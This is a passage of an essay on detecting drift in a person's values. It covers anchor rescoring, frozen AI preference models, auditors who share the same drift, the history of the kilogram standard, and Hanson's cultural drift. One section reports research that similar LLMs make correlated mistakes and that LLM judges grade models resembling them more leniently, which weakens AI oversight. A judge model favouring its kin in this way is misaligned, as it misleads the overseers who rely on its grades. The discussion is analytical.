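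Li recommends that people periodically rescore the anchors, in case the meaning of a criterion has shifted. This is sensible for a company, which wants its judge to match what people want now, but risky for someone guarding against value drift, because the new scores would come from people whose standards may have drifted. A safer way to replace an ageing anchor is to judge it alongside its replacement for a few rounds while the old one still makes sense. This links the new verdicts to the old ones, although each replacement adds some noise.

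The subtraction also assumes that the judge's standard has moved equally for the anchor and for whatever else she is judging. That may well be false when people judge themselves. The woman who gives 3% might still tell a stranger on her salary that he ought to give 10%, while accepting her own reasons for giving less. Her anchors about strangers would then show no drift, so the subtraction would not correct her verdict on herself. At least one anchor should describe somebody very like her, with a mortgage and children.

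In Zhang and colleagues' study, the anchor also differed from its targets because a human had written it and the researchers rated it well above the AI ideas. It may have looked better by contrast when it was judged again after a round of AI ideas. That would have raised the anchor's score but not the targets' scores, so subtracting the anchor's change would have been unfair to the AI ideas. The study could not rule this out. Li's pooled set of anchors has a related weakness, since a judge who has changed on only one topic will score just a few of them differently.

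The test that Chen and colleagues ran on their 18 models is a good way to check this assumption, and a person with a few dozen anchors can run it too. She sets one anchor aside, uses the average change in the others to predict how her verdict on it has changed, and repeats this for each anchor. If the predictions are accurate, she has some grounds for applying the same correction elsewhere. If they are accurate for anchors about money but not for those about family, her standards have not all changed by the same amount, and she needs a separate correction for each subject.

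Recognising the anchor causes a different kind of error. A woman who remembers giving the shelter a 5 may give it a 5 again to be consistent. If her standard has moved by two points and she answers half of her anchors from memory, the anchors will show an average shift of only one point. She will underestimate her own drift and attribute the missing point to a change in her charity.

Zhang and colleagues tried to keep raters from recognizing the ideas by shuffling them and presenting them all in the same format, but they accept that familiarity may have affected the ratings. In a separate group of 24 people who rated all seven ideas twice, ratings rose by 0.13 points on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.24 to 0.51, so repetition could still explain the whole 0.44. Examination boards can avoid the problem by giving old scripts to examiners who have never seen them.

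Someone who wants to test her own standards can't hand the anchors to a different judge, so she has to make them hard to remember. She could judge 100 cases at the start and leave them with a friend, who brings back a different 20 at each of five later sittings, mixed with new cases. She would then see each anchor only twice, years apart. Each later average would be noisier, because the average of 20 verdicts has more than twice the error of the average of 100. She should also leave out the most memorable cases, although these may be the ones she cares about most.

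## AI models of a person's past preferences

Anchors and written snapshots cover only the questions that people thought to ask at the start. A woman of forty-five may have to decide whether her charity should pay to move families away from a flooding coast, and nothing she wrote at twenty-five mentions anything like it. To find out whether her present answer shows drift, she needs to know how she would have answered at twenty-five.

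A preference model is an AI model fitted to a person's past choices or statements to predict what she would have said. It only imitates her answers and is not an exact copy of her mind, so it can be wrong about her from the day it is built.

### How to build one and freeze it

The simplest preference models consist of a few numbers, such as the weights that Boerstler and colleagues estimated for each participant in the kidney studies. These weights can predict a person's choice between two patients she has never read about. They cannot predict her choice about the flooding coast, because that case has none of the features the weights apply to.

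For open questions, builders start from a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. They can make it answer as a particular person by prompting or fine-tuning it. In prompting, they put a record of the person before each question, with an instruction to answer as she would. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on her own words, which changes the numbers that determine its output.

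In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) modeled 1,052 American adults by prompting a language model. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society, producing a transcript of about 6,500 words. The participants also took a personality test, played games for real money and answered the General Social Survey. To predict a survey answer, the team gave the model the person's transcript and told it to imitate that person. They dropped survey questions that overlapped too closely with the interview, so that the model couldn't copy the answer from the transcript.

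*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) modelled 500 people from their past answers to the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has run for 41 years. All three language models tested made more accurate predictions from the raw list of a person's questions and answers than from a written summary. Longer records also helped, with diminishing gains.

To detect drift in her preferences by forty-five, a woman would build the model at twenty-five. She would withhold a few hundred of her answers from it and count how often it predicts them correctly, because every later comparison depends on knowing its error rate before she changed. Then she would save the record, the wording of the instruction, the settings and the language model. Saving the language model is difficult if a company runs it on its own computers, and Park and colleagues warn that the closed model they used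 may behave differently from one version to the next. She could instead use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and keep it on a disk for twenty years. At forty-five she would answer a set of new questions before seeing the model's answers, and someone would count the disagreements.

### How accurate the models are

The first version of the study by Park and colleagues became known for a figure of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this is not the share of answers that the models got right. The participants had taken the survey again two weeks later, and the team used their consistency as the yardstick:

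normalised accuracy = share of answers the model predicts ÷ share of answers the person repeats after two weeks

Models given only a person's demographic facts scored about 70% on this scale. A later revision of the study, which uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
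| Language model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model, fine-tuned on other participants' records and answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The model got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, so the ratio of about 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5) makes it sound more accurate than it was. Interviews and surveys also did not improve predictions about the money games. On a scale from 0 to 1, these predictions missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions from demographic facts alone. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Such a model may therefore predict what a woman says about generosity better than what she does with her money.

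In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of such models, often called "digital twins". They built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on topics such as hiring algorithms and misinformation.

Accuracy in this test measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than other people have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

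| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The long record raised accuracy by only 0.002 over the 14 demographic facts, a difference that could be due to chance. Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did little better. The correlation improved more. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while their twins predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but the twins rank the two people correctly. A correct ranking helps a company decide which customers to call, but it is less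 useful to a woman who wants to know whether her own minimum has moved.

Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results, with an accuracy of 0.788 on the same kind of measure and a correlation of 0.59. But they tested their models on questions from the same survey that supplied the records, and Park and colleagues also used a well-known survey. Peng and colleagues used much new material and found that twins reproduced a famous experimental effect in its classic form but not in a new one, probably because the language model had learned of it from published accounts. Since a preference model is most useful for new questions, Peng and colleagues' lower figures are probably the better guide to how well such a model would detect drift.

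### A predictor for patients who can no longer decide

The nearest practical use is in hospitals. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She wrote no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. When it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives predict a patient's wishes only slightly better than chance, even in research settings.

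The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's wishes from those of demographically similar people. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own reasons and values. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest fine-tuning a language model on the patient's emails, posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. The model would predict which treatment she would choose, how certain she would be, and how much she would want her family involved.

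Their team has not yet tested a full prototype. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the closest thing so far, a predictor that uses data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. It predicts whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best of its three versions was right 70.6% of the time, and all three did better than the participants' partners. This is encouraging for doctors, but it concerns a single yes-or-no question.

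Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer the published criticisms. Starke and Jox, who later helped develop the Swiss predictor, feared that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the majority view in its original training data. Sharadin pointed out that irrelevant features of a question, such as its politeness, can change a language model's output. Several critics added that nobody can verify a prediction about a patient who can no longer answer. Earp and colleagues reply that only experiments can show how serious the first two problems are, and that the third applies to every method, including asking the family. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises such models for ignoring the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships.

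The woman who wants to detect drift has an advantage over these doctors because at twenty-five she can still correct the model herself. Some of the arguments for and against such models reverse when the aim is to detect drift. Bishop objects that a predictor built on static data can't allow for experiences that transform a person, but someone who wants to know whether an experience has transformed her needs a model that it hasn't affected. Earp and colleagues would let patients exclude decade-old posts that no longer reflect their values, and they count the possibility of including data from recent weeks as an advantage. Both ideas make sense in medicine, but they would make the model useless as a baseline for detecting drift.

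Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the whole approach faces a dilemma. If a patient's record contains evidence about the decision, doctors and relatives would do better to read it themselves, because fine-tuning removes who she was talking to, when, and whether she was joking. If the record contains no such evidence, the model relies on patterns from other people's writing, and nobody can tell this from the output. Marchegiani would instead use software that searches the record and displays relevant statements word for word, with their dates.

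The two cases are less separate than this suggests. Park and colleagues found that their interviewees had directly answered about one survey question in ten, and had given some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A letter in which the woman describes her grandparents' refusal to leave a drowned village is some evidence of what she thought about relocating families, though it doesn't settle the matter. Marchegiani could reply that her family can draw the inference themselves, and in a hospital that is a good answer. But when checking for drift, the reader may be the woman herself, who has already interpreted "10% of income" in a way that suited her. A frozen model's inference may be poor, but it doesn't change with her. She could use the model to find suspicious answers, then search the dated record for passages that bear on them.

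### Finding 5% drift with an 85% model

Suppose the frozen model agreed with her on 85% of two-way choices at the start. Since then drift has flipped 5% of her choices, and the flips are as likely to fall where the model was right as where it was wrong. She and the model now disagree if the model was wrong and she kept her choice, or if the model was right and she changed it:

disagreement = (0.15 × 0.95) + (0.85 × 0.05) = 0.1425 + 0.0425 = 0.185

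Disagreement has risen from 15% to 18.5%. The rise is smaller than the drift because some of the flips bring her round to an answer that the model had wrongly predicted. If e is the model's error rate and d the share of choices that drift has flipped,

rise in disagreement = d × (1 − 2e)

Over 200 choices, she should expect 30 disagreements without drift and 37 with it. The standard deviation of the count is √(200 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 5, so 37 is 1.4 standard deviations above 30. A person whose values had not changed would produce at least 37 disagreements about one time in ten. Over 1,000 choices, the expected counts are 150 and 185, the standard deviation is about 11.3, and the gap is about 3 standard deviations, which is hard to attribute to chance.

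The next table shows how many choices she needs for an 80% chance of detecting the same 5% drift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The third row uses the Swiss predictor's accuracy, although that figure is for one question put to many people.

| Agreement before any drift | Rise in disagreement | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 points | about 220 |
| 85% | 3.5 points | about 860 |
| 70.6% | 2.1 points | about 3,900 |
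| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

At 60 choices a session, the pace of the kidney studies, 860 choices would take about fifteen sessions.

These figures assume that she knows the original error rate exactly. If she measured it on 1,000 choices at age twenty-five, sampling error in that measurement shrinks the gap from 3.1 standard deviations to about 2.2. If she used only 200 choices, the gap falls to 1.3, which is again small enough to be due to chance. It is therefore worth putting as much effort into the first test as into the one twenty years later.

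A better language model won't remove all of the error either. On difficult kidney choices, people made their usual choice about 86% of the time, so even a model that always predicted the usual choice would be wrong about 14% of the time. She can reduce this error by answering each question on three evenings and taking the majority answer. If her answers are independent, the majority will match her usual choice about 95% of the time, up from 86% for a single answer.

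### When the error is not constant

The calculation assumes that the model's error rate stays constant, but it may rise as the world changes. A model she froze at twenty-five contains nothing about the inventions, laws and disasters of the next twenty years. If its accuracy on questions about them is 81.5% instead of 85%, she will disagree with it 18.5% of the time without having drifted, the same rate that 5% drift would produce. Asking more questions makes this false alarm worse, because over 1,000 choices the disagreement rate will be 3 standard deviations above the baseline, just as it would be with real drift.

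She can mix in questions about matters that haven't changed much, such as whether to lie to a sick friend. If disagreement has risen only on the new topics, a likely explanation is that the model lacks data on them, but if it has risen on the old ones too, drift becomes more plausible. This check can miss drift if her values have changed only on the new topics.

Stereotypes cause the opposite error. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers were closer to those of a language model that knew nothing about the person (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own (0.252). They were closer still to the answers of models given only demographic facts (0.132). In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), twins running on five language models refused a vaccine in a standard scenario between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time,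 while roughly 45% of people typically refuse it.

A model that fills gaps with typical answers will be worst at detecting drift towards the typical. Suppose 5% of the woman's choices have flipped, all of them choices where the model had wrongly given her the common view. Her disagreement with the model then drops from 15% to 10%, and she seems to have moved closer to her younger self. If the flips all fall on choices that the model had right, disagreement rises to 20%. The woman whose minimum for giving fell from 10% to 3% moved towards what most people around her do, so such a model could easily miss the change.

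Richer records and newer language models seem to reduce the problem. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, models given only demographic facts about a person matched a generic model's answers 75% of the time and the person's answers 61% of the time. Models given interviews and survey answers matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73%.

The base model can also bring in present values, which is most likely when somebody builds the preference model late. Suppose that at forty-five the woman fits a current language model to her old letters. On topics the letters don't cover, the model draws on training text that includes writing from the past twenty years, so it reflects attitudes she may have picked up over the same period. The model and the woman will then agree, much as Smith's respondents agreed with the past selves they had reconstructed from their present opinions.

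Telling a language model to answer as if it were twenty years ago may not help much. Zhang and Ma modelled participants in a survey that ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, and varied the dates and news they gave the language models. In three of the four models, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point regardless of the date or news, although the models usually recognised the date. People's answers may not have changed much over those months, so a test over decades could turn out differently. Until someone runs one, it is safer to build the model of a person at the time and keep the old base model, even though its knowledge of the world will go out of date.

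### The cost of holding people to their past preferences

Even an accurate model of a person's past preferences can do harm if she follows it while the world changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates 1,000 people, each with an AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space, as are the norms that currently suit their society. These norms drift gradually or shift suddenly. At each step, people learn from their surroundings and neighbours. The assistant keeps a running average of the person's past values and pulls the person towards that average.

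With a single person and norms that change at a constant speed, the equations have an exact solution. In the long run, the number of steps by which the person's values trail the norms is

lag = (pull + update rate) ÷ (update rate × learning rate)

The update rate is how quickly the assistant's record follows the person, and the learning rate is how quickly the person adapts to the surroundings. The table uses the simulation's default pull (0.1) and learning rate (0.05).

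| Assistant | Steps behind |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Update rate 0.5 | 24 |
| Update rate 0.1 (the default) | 40 |
| Update rate 0.01 | 220 |
| Frozen | grows without limit |

With a frozen record, the person eventually moves at a third of the speed of the norms and keeps falling further behind. A stronger pull also slowed recovery from sudden shifts, especially when the assistant updated slowly. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any increase in the pull leaves the person worse off in the long run.

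Those assumptions determine much of the result. The simulation measures people's success by how closely their values, and the values their assistants act on, match current norms, so resisting a change always counts as a loss. The abolitionists who moved to a slave port would score better if they stopped opposing slavery. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are making no ethical claim and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. They also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should make decisions using a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values. On that view, the frozen model would get some weight in a decision but could not block it on its own.

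The harm also depends on how much the model influences the person. It will influence a woman very little if she consults it once in ten years and treats a disagreement as a reason to think again. If she adopted its answer every time they disagreed, the influence would be strong and often in the wrong direction. In the example with 1,000 choices, about 142 of the 185 disagreements come from the model's errors and only about 43 from drift, so more than three quarters of her changes would move her to answers she did not hold at twenty-five.

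## When every auditor shares the drift

When a frozen model's answer differs from that of the woman it imitates, someone has to work out which is wrong. She may have drifted, and the friends who could check her may have dropped to 3% along with her. Taken far enough, this doubt seems to prove that nobody can ever know that their values have stayed the same.

### The regress

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

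1. A finding of "no drift" rests on somebody's judgement.
2. That judge may have drifted, so somebody else has to check the judge.
3. The same influences have reached everyone who could do the checking.
4. Therefore nobody can trust a finding of "no drift".

The first premise is true, but some findings need much less judgement than others. Suppose a woman wrote ten years ago that she should give away 10% of her income, and now thinks 3% is enough. A clerk can calculate the seven-point drop without any opinion about generosity, and he would get the same result even if he had become less generous himself over those ten years. Values affect the result when someone chooses what to record, interprets the word "income", or decides whether seven points is a lot. She can reduce the part of the work that needs a trustworthy judge, but she can't eliminate it.

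The second premise is too strong. The regress rules out certainty, but few people are looking for certainty. People believe a bathroom scale, which may also be wrong, without first having someone check the scale, then the weights used to check it, and so on. They want the chance of error to be low, and a few checks can achieve that. If three judges each have a 20% chance of missing a drift, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

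This answer works only if the mistakes are independent, which the third premise denies.

### How much similar auditors add

Shared drift is a change that reaches a person and her auditors through the same cause, so that they still agree. The third premise assumes that all drift is like this. It is more useful to ask how likely that is. Suppose a drift has occurred, and let c be the chance that it has reached every auditor, in which case they all miss it. Otherwise, each of the n auditors has an independent chance m of missing it:

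chance that all n miss it = c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

The table uses c = 0.1 and m = 0.2. Its last column gives the probability that the woman has drifted, given that every auditor has reported no drift. This column assumes that the probability was 50% before the audits and that auditors never raise false alarms.

| Auditors | Chance that all miss a drift | Chance of drift after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
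| 1 | 0.280 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.136 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.100 | 9% |
| Any larger number | 0.100 | 9% |

The conclusion of the regress therefore holds in full only when c is 1. A clean report from three auditors cuts the chance of drift from 50% to about 10%, which is a useful reduction. Adding more auditors after the third gains almost nothing, because the chance of a miss can't fall below c. If c is 0.9, a clean report from five auditors only lowers the chance of drift from 50% to 47%.

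An auditor with a different history can get below this floor. Suppose that when a drift has reached all of the woman's friends, there is a 30% chance that it has also reached her cousin abroad, who otherwise misses drift as often as they do. One friend and the cousin then both miss it with probability

0.1 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) + 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.044 + 0.036 = 0.080

The cousin and one friend together miss fewer drifts than a hundred friends, assuming the cousin knows her well enough to notice a change. If he would miss half of all drifts even when his own values had not changed, he and one friend together miss 15.5%, which is worse than two friends. He is still worth adding to three friends, since the four of them miss only 6.9%.

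She can't estimate c by counting how often her friends agree with her, because they agree both when nobody has drifted and when everybody has. She has to look at possible causes of shared drift, such as whether they read the same things, work in the same trade or grew rich in the same years.

### Several copies of the morning paper

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described what happens when c is 1. In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone is unsure when a train leaves and checks by picturing a page of the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that the remembered page can't confirm the remembered time unless the memory of the page can itself be tested. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

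A second copy of a newspaper can reveal that a smudge turned a 3 into an 8, because smudges differ from copy to copy, but it can't reveal a reporter's mistake, which appears in every copy. Similarly, friends whose values have drifted together can still catch one another's slips of memory or arithmetic, and this may give them undeserved confidence about everything else.

Section 258 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* describes a diarist who writes "S" on every day that he has a certain sensation, which only he can identify. Wittgenstein argues that the diarist has no criterion for using the sign correctly, since whatever seems right to him will count as right. A woman who writes "I was fair today" every evening for twenty years has a similar problem. Her entries show that she seemed fair to herself, and they would look the same if her idea of fairness had changed completely.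 But Wittgenstein chose a sensation because nobody else could check it. Fairness is easier to check, just as a traveller unsure of a train's departure time can walk to the station and find out. The woman can write down how she treated a clerk, and a stranger can judge that.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

Someone who doubts her friends might ask several AI models instead, preferably from different companies. The more often the models make the same mistakes, the less this helps. Researchers can measure how often that happens on questions with known answers, but no one can measure it for values.

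Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice tests. On one set of 14,042 questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

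Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduced agreement on wrong answers. In the set of 71 models, this agreement was 2.2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and about 5.5 points higher when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

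Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for how accurate the models are. Two unrelated models that each get 90% of questions right will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually coincide on 91%, then

similarity = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

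The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Among 130 models, each compared only with models of roughly equal ability from other developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Anyone choosing an auditor would prefer the most capable models, but those are also the most alike in their mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge marked a small model from its own family right 71% of the time and a larger model from another company right 67% of the time, although the small model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the larger one 51%. A model that has picked up the same attitudes as the woman it monitors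 might be lenient with her for a similar reason, though the researchers didn't test that.

The problem persisted in October 2026. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A majority vote of 15 independent judges, each right 80% of the time, would be right more than 99% of the time.

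These studies measured factual errors at a single date, not shared drift in values over time. Still, new models from every company absorb current attitudes from their training text, so they could drift together, while a saved model would stay the same.

### The kilogram and its copies

Metrologists, the scientists who maintain units of measurement, faced the regress with the kilogram. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder kept near Paris by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The cylinder had six official copies made of the same alloy. *Kilogram*, a page from the American standards institute NIST, lists three periods in which BIPM compared the cylinder with copies, the last from 1988 to 1992. Over about a century, the official copies had gained roughly 50 micrograms on average relative to the cylinder.

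Either the copies had grown heavier or the cylinder had grown lighter, and comparing them could not show which. NIST thinks it was probably some of both. Officially, the cylinder could not change, because it defined the kilogram. If someone had filed off a corner, National Geographic (2018) explained, it would still have weighed exactly one kilogram, and every other kilogram in the world would have had to be adjusted. Similarly, a person who measures her values by what she thinks today cannot detect that they have drifted, because she is using her current views as the standard.

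The copies' greater number is a weak reason to side with them. They were made of the same metal and had been cleaned the same way, so one cause could have changed them all.

A later episode is closer to shared drift. For everyday calibrations, BIPM used a set of working standards, which it kept consistent by comparing them with one another. In 2014 it brought out the cylinder for a special check. CIPM (2015), the committee that supervises BIPM, recorded that the unit BIPM maintained with these standards had drifted by 35 µg in 22 years. BIPM had to update the certificates it had issued for one-kilogram standards from 2003 to 2013. The official copies, which had spent those years in the safe with the cylinder, had changed in mass by only about 1 µg relative to it.

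Stock (2021), in *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*, attributes the change to wear. Weighing wore down all the working standards, so comparing them with one another could not show the full loss. BIPM now weighs its standards less often overall and divides them into groups with three very different levels of use. A person checking her values can apply the same idea. A friend she consults once in ten years has absorbed less from her than one she talks to every week, and a set of cases she never rereads can show how familiarity has changed her view of the cases she does reread.

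On 20 May 2019, metrologists replaced the cylinder with the Planck constant, a quantity in quantum physics that is the same everywhere. They fixed its numerical value and defined the kilogram from it. Laboratories still need a way to get from the constant to an actual weight. One method balances the weight against an electromagnetic force. Another adds up the masses of all the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. Because the two methods work so differently, a single fault is unlikely to throw both off by the same amount.

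According to BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025), some experiments differed by more than their stated uncertainties, so for now the world uses an average of their results. Under BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025), laboratories subtract 12 µg from masses that trace back to the old cylinder, starting on 1 March 2026. The average has an uncertainty of 20 µg. Laboratories can still make errors, but the constant gives them a standard outside themselves to check against.

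### Whether values have a constant

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, an entire society can drift together and be mistaken, as slave-owning societies were, so agreement among drifted auditors doesn't make them right.

But a realist can only find out what the moral facts are by using moral judgement. In *Your Conscience Is Not a Moral Oracle*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that feelings of conscience come mostly from our genes, parents, teachers and other role models, and have no direct access to moral truth. A realist can reply that societies with little contact have reached some of the same conclusions, such as that it is wrong to betray a friend, much as two very different instruments give nearly the same value for the kilogram. This agreement is some evidence, but it would be stronger if those societies didn't share an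 evolutionary history, which could have given them the same feelings whether or not the feelings were accurate. Realists can also say that people correct their feelings through argument, and that astronomy also started from untested eyesight.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes. They can still make sense of value drift, because its definition refers to reasons the person would accept, not to moral truth. For them, the 10% written in the note can be a standard, as the metal cylinder was, because somebody chose it. Unlike the cylinder, the written number doesn't wear away. But the choice can be challenged. If the woman asks why a 25-year-old should set the standard, an anti-realist can only point to something else that she, or someone, cares about.

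Realists and anti-realists can therefore both use a dated record to detect change without first settling their disagreement. They differ over what to do when the record shows a change. A realist can ask whether the younger or the older woman was closer to the truth, while an anti-realist has to ask whose standard matters to the person deciding.

Suffering is perhaps the best candidate for a constant that both could accept. Even *Your Conscience Is Not a Moral Oracle* treats the claim that suffering tends to be bad as an easy truth. How much a toothache hurts probably varies less from century to century than what counts as honourable. An evaluator could ask whether a new way of life causes more pain than the old one, and the answer would depend relatively little on fashion. But she would also have to decide how much a hen's pain matters compared with cheap eggs, and her view of that can drift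 too.

### A culture that moves together

Hanson thinks shared drift is already happening on the largest scale. In *Beware Moral Fashion*, he argues that the world used to contain hundreds of thousands of small, poor cultures. Famine, disease and war destroyed those whose morals served them badly. Now there are few distinct cultures and little pressure on them, yet their values change faster. He calls this cultural drift and thinks much of it is fashion, which people follow because joining a new trend early brings status.

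Hanson takes the idea of moral fashion from Paul Graham, who wrote that people can't see a fashion while they are inside it and that they mistake moral fashion for goodness. Graham's remedy is to look for views peculiar to one's own time and compare them with those of other times. Hanson objects that this works only if fashion keeps returning to the same region. Suppose a society's moral standard is off by about one point each decade, in a random direction, around a fixed centre. The average of ten independent decades will then be off by only 1/√10, or about 0.3 points. But if each decade's step starts from where the last one ended, the typical distance from the starting point is √10, or about 3.2 points, after one century and 6.3 after four, and it grows without limit. Averaging the past century would then show only roughly where the society has been lately.

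In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson gives another reason why the errors don't cancel. Modern people inherit abstract values, such as equality, more than specific rituals. They have to infer these values from what others do, and each person infers something slightly different. The differences would average out if everyone learned from different examples, but millions of people learn from the same films, songs and famous events, so they make the same errors. In the formula for auditors, these shared examples raise c.

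Outside comparison is disappearing too. Societies used to learn by copying more successful neighbours, but this has made them so alike that *Your Conscience Is Not a Moral Oracle* concludes there is little left to gain from it. Of the three remedies Hanson can think of, two tie government to a measurable target. In one version, speculators would bet on which policies would bring forward the day when a million people live in space, and the government would adopt the policies the odds favoured. Such a target is hard to reinterpret as moral fashions change, but a cruel society might reach it sooner than a kind one. People would also have to stay committed to the target for generations. That commitment is itself a value that can drift, and *Beware Moral Fashion* accepts that it might not last.

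Critics have questioned Hanson's grounds for calling any of this a failure. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk he gave in 2024, points out that he wants his audience to look at their culture from outside. If the Amish replace liberal societies because they have more children, then from outside, selection has worked as usual. The things Hanson worries about losing, such as innovation and liberty, are losses to people who already value them. Hanson agreed, and said that people who liked Roman culture should have wanted to stop Christian culture from replacing it. He said the outside view is meant to show such people the threat. Someone answered that valuing a culture's contents is part of belonging to it, so the view is still from inside.

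Another reader asked Hanson whether population size was ultimately the only criterion for judging cultures. A third replied that evolutionary accounts are predictions about which cultures will last, not judgments of them. That seems right, and it weakens "maladaptive" as a criticism, because a society can be heading for extinction and still be living by its values.

Other readers doubt that the changes are random or bad. One thought morals have moved in a definite direction, roughly towards utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that does the most good overall. That isn't decisive, because random walks often seem to have a direction in hindsight, and a shared cause can also push everyone the same way. Another pointed out that most people in 1500 would have been horrified to see women voting, and asked whether we would be better off if our culture had been frozen then. Few people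 today would say yes, but their values were shaped by those 500 years of change.

Hanson's account of where moral change comes from is mostly plausible conjecture, since he doesn't measure how much of that change is fashion. But even if that account is wrong, he is right that as societies grow more alike, each has fewer outside auditors that could tell it its values have drifted.

The same question has come up inside effective altruism. One member asked others what might make them leave, and a couple of them mentioned that the movement's values might drift. This puzzled the member, who assumed everyone would notice if the movement stopped caring about effectiveness or altruism. Some years later, the member saw that concern for the distant future had become dominant, money was going to long shots rather than proven programmes, and some of it paid for comforts that members didn't need. The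 member concluded that some people may leave a movement to keep their values.

A reader replied that these were changes of strategy, and that core values such as seeking the truth were intact. That may be so, but a movement can almost always say this, and the more abstractly it describes its core values, the fewer changes could count as departures from them.

Departures also hide drift from those who remain. Suppose 70 of 100 members have moved to a new standard and 30 hold the old one. If 25 of the 30 leave, dissent drops from 30% to about 7%, although nobody has changed their mind. A movement that wants to know whether it has drifted should therefore question the people who left before they take on the values of their new surroundings.

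### Outsiders, dissent and gradual correction

People who left, foreigners and old texts can all serve as outside auditors, as could a saved copy of an earlier mind if one existed. Outsiders usually disagree with the person to begin with, so the audit has to measure whether the disagreement has grown. At twenty-five, the woman's minimum was 10% and her cousin's was 12%, a gap of two points. At thirty-five, hers is 3% and his is still 12%, so the gap has grown by seven points, the size of her drift. Someone who saw only the later gap of nine points would overestimate her drift.

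If nobody had recorded the individual figures, the wider gap wouldn't show which of them had moved, just as the 50 µg gap didn't show whether the cylinder had changed. Comparing both with a third person helps. If the cousin and an old teacher differ by as much as they ever did, and both now differ more from the woman, she is probably the one who has changed. This inference is weak if the cousin and the teacher live in the same town.

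Agreement among similar auditors means little, so it makes sense to look at their disagreements instead. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the majority of the 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of questions, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. At least one model was therefore right on about nine in ten of the questions that the majority got wrong. A majority vote discards those correct answers, but a person who looked into every disagreement would have had a warning.

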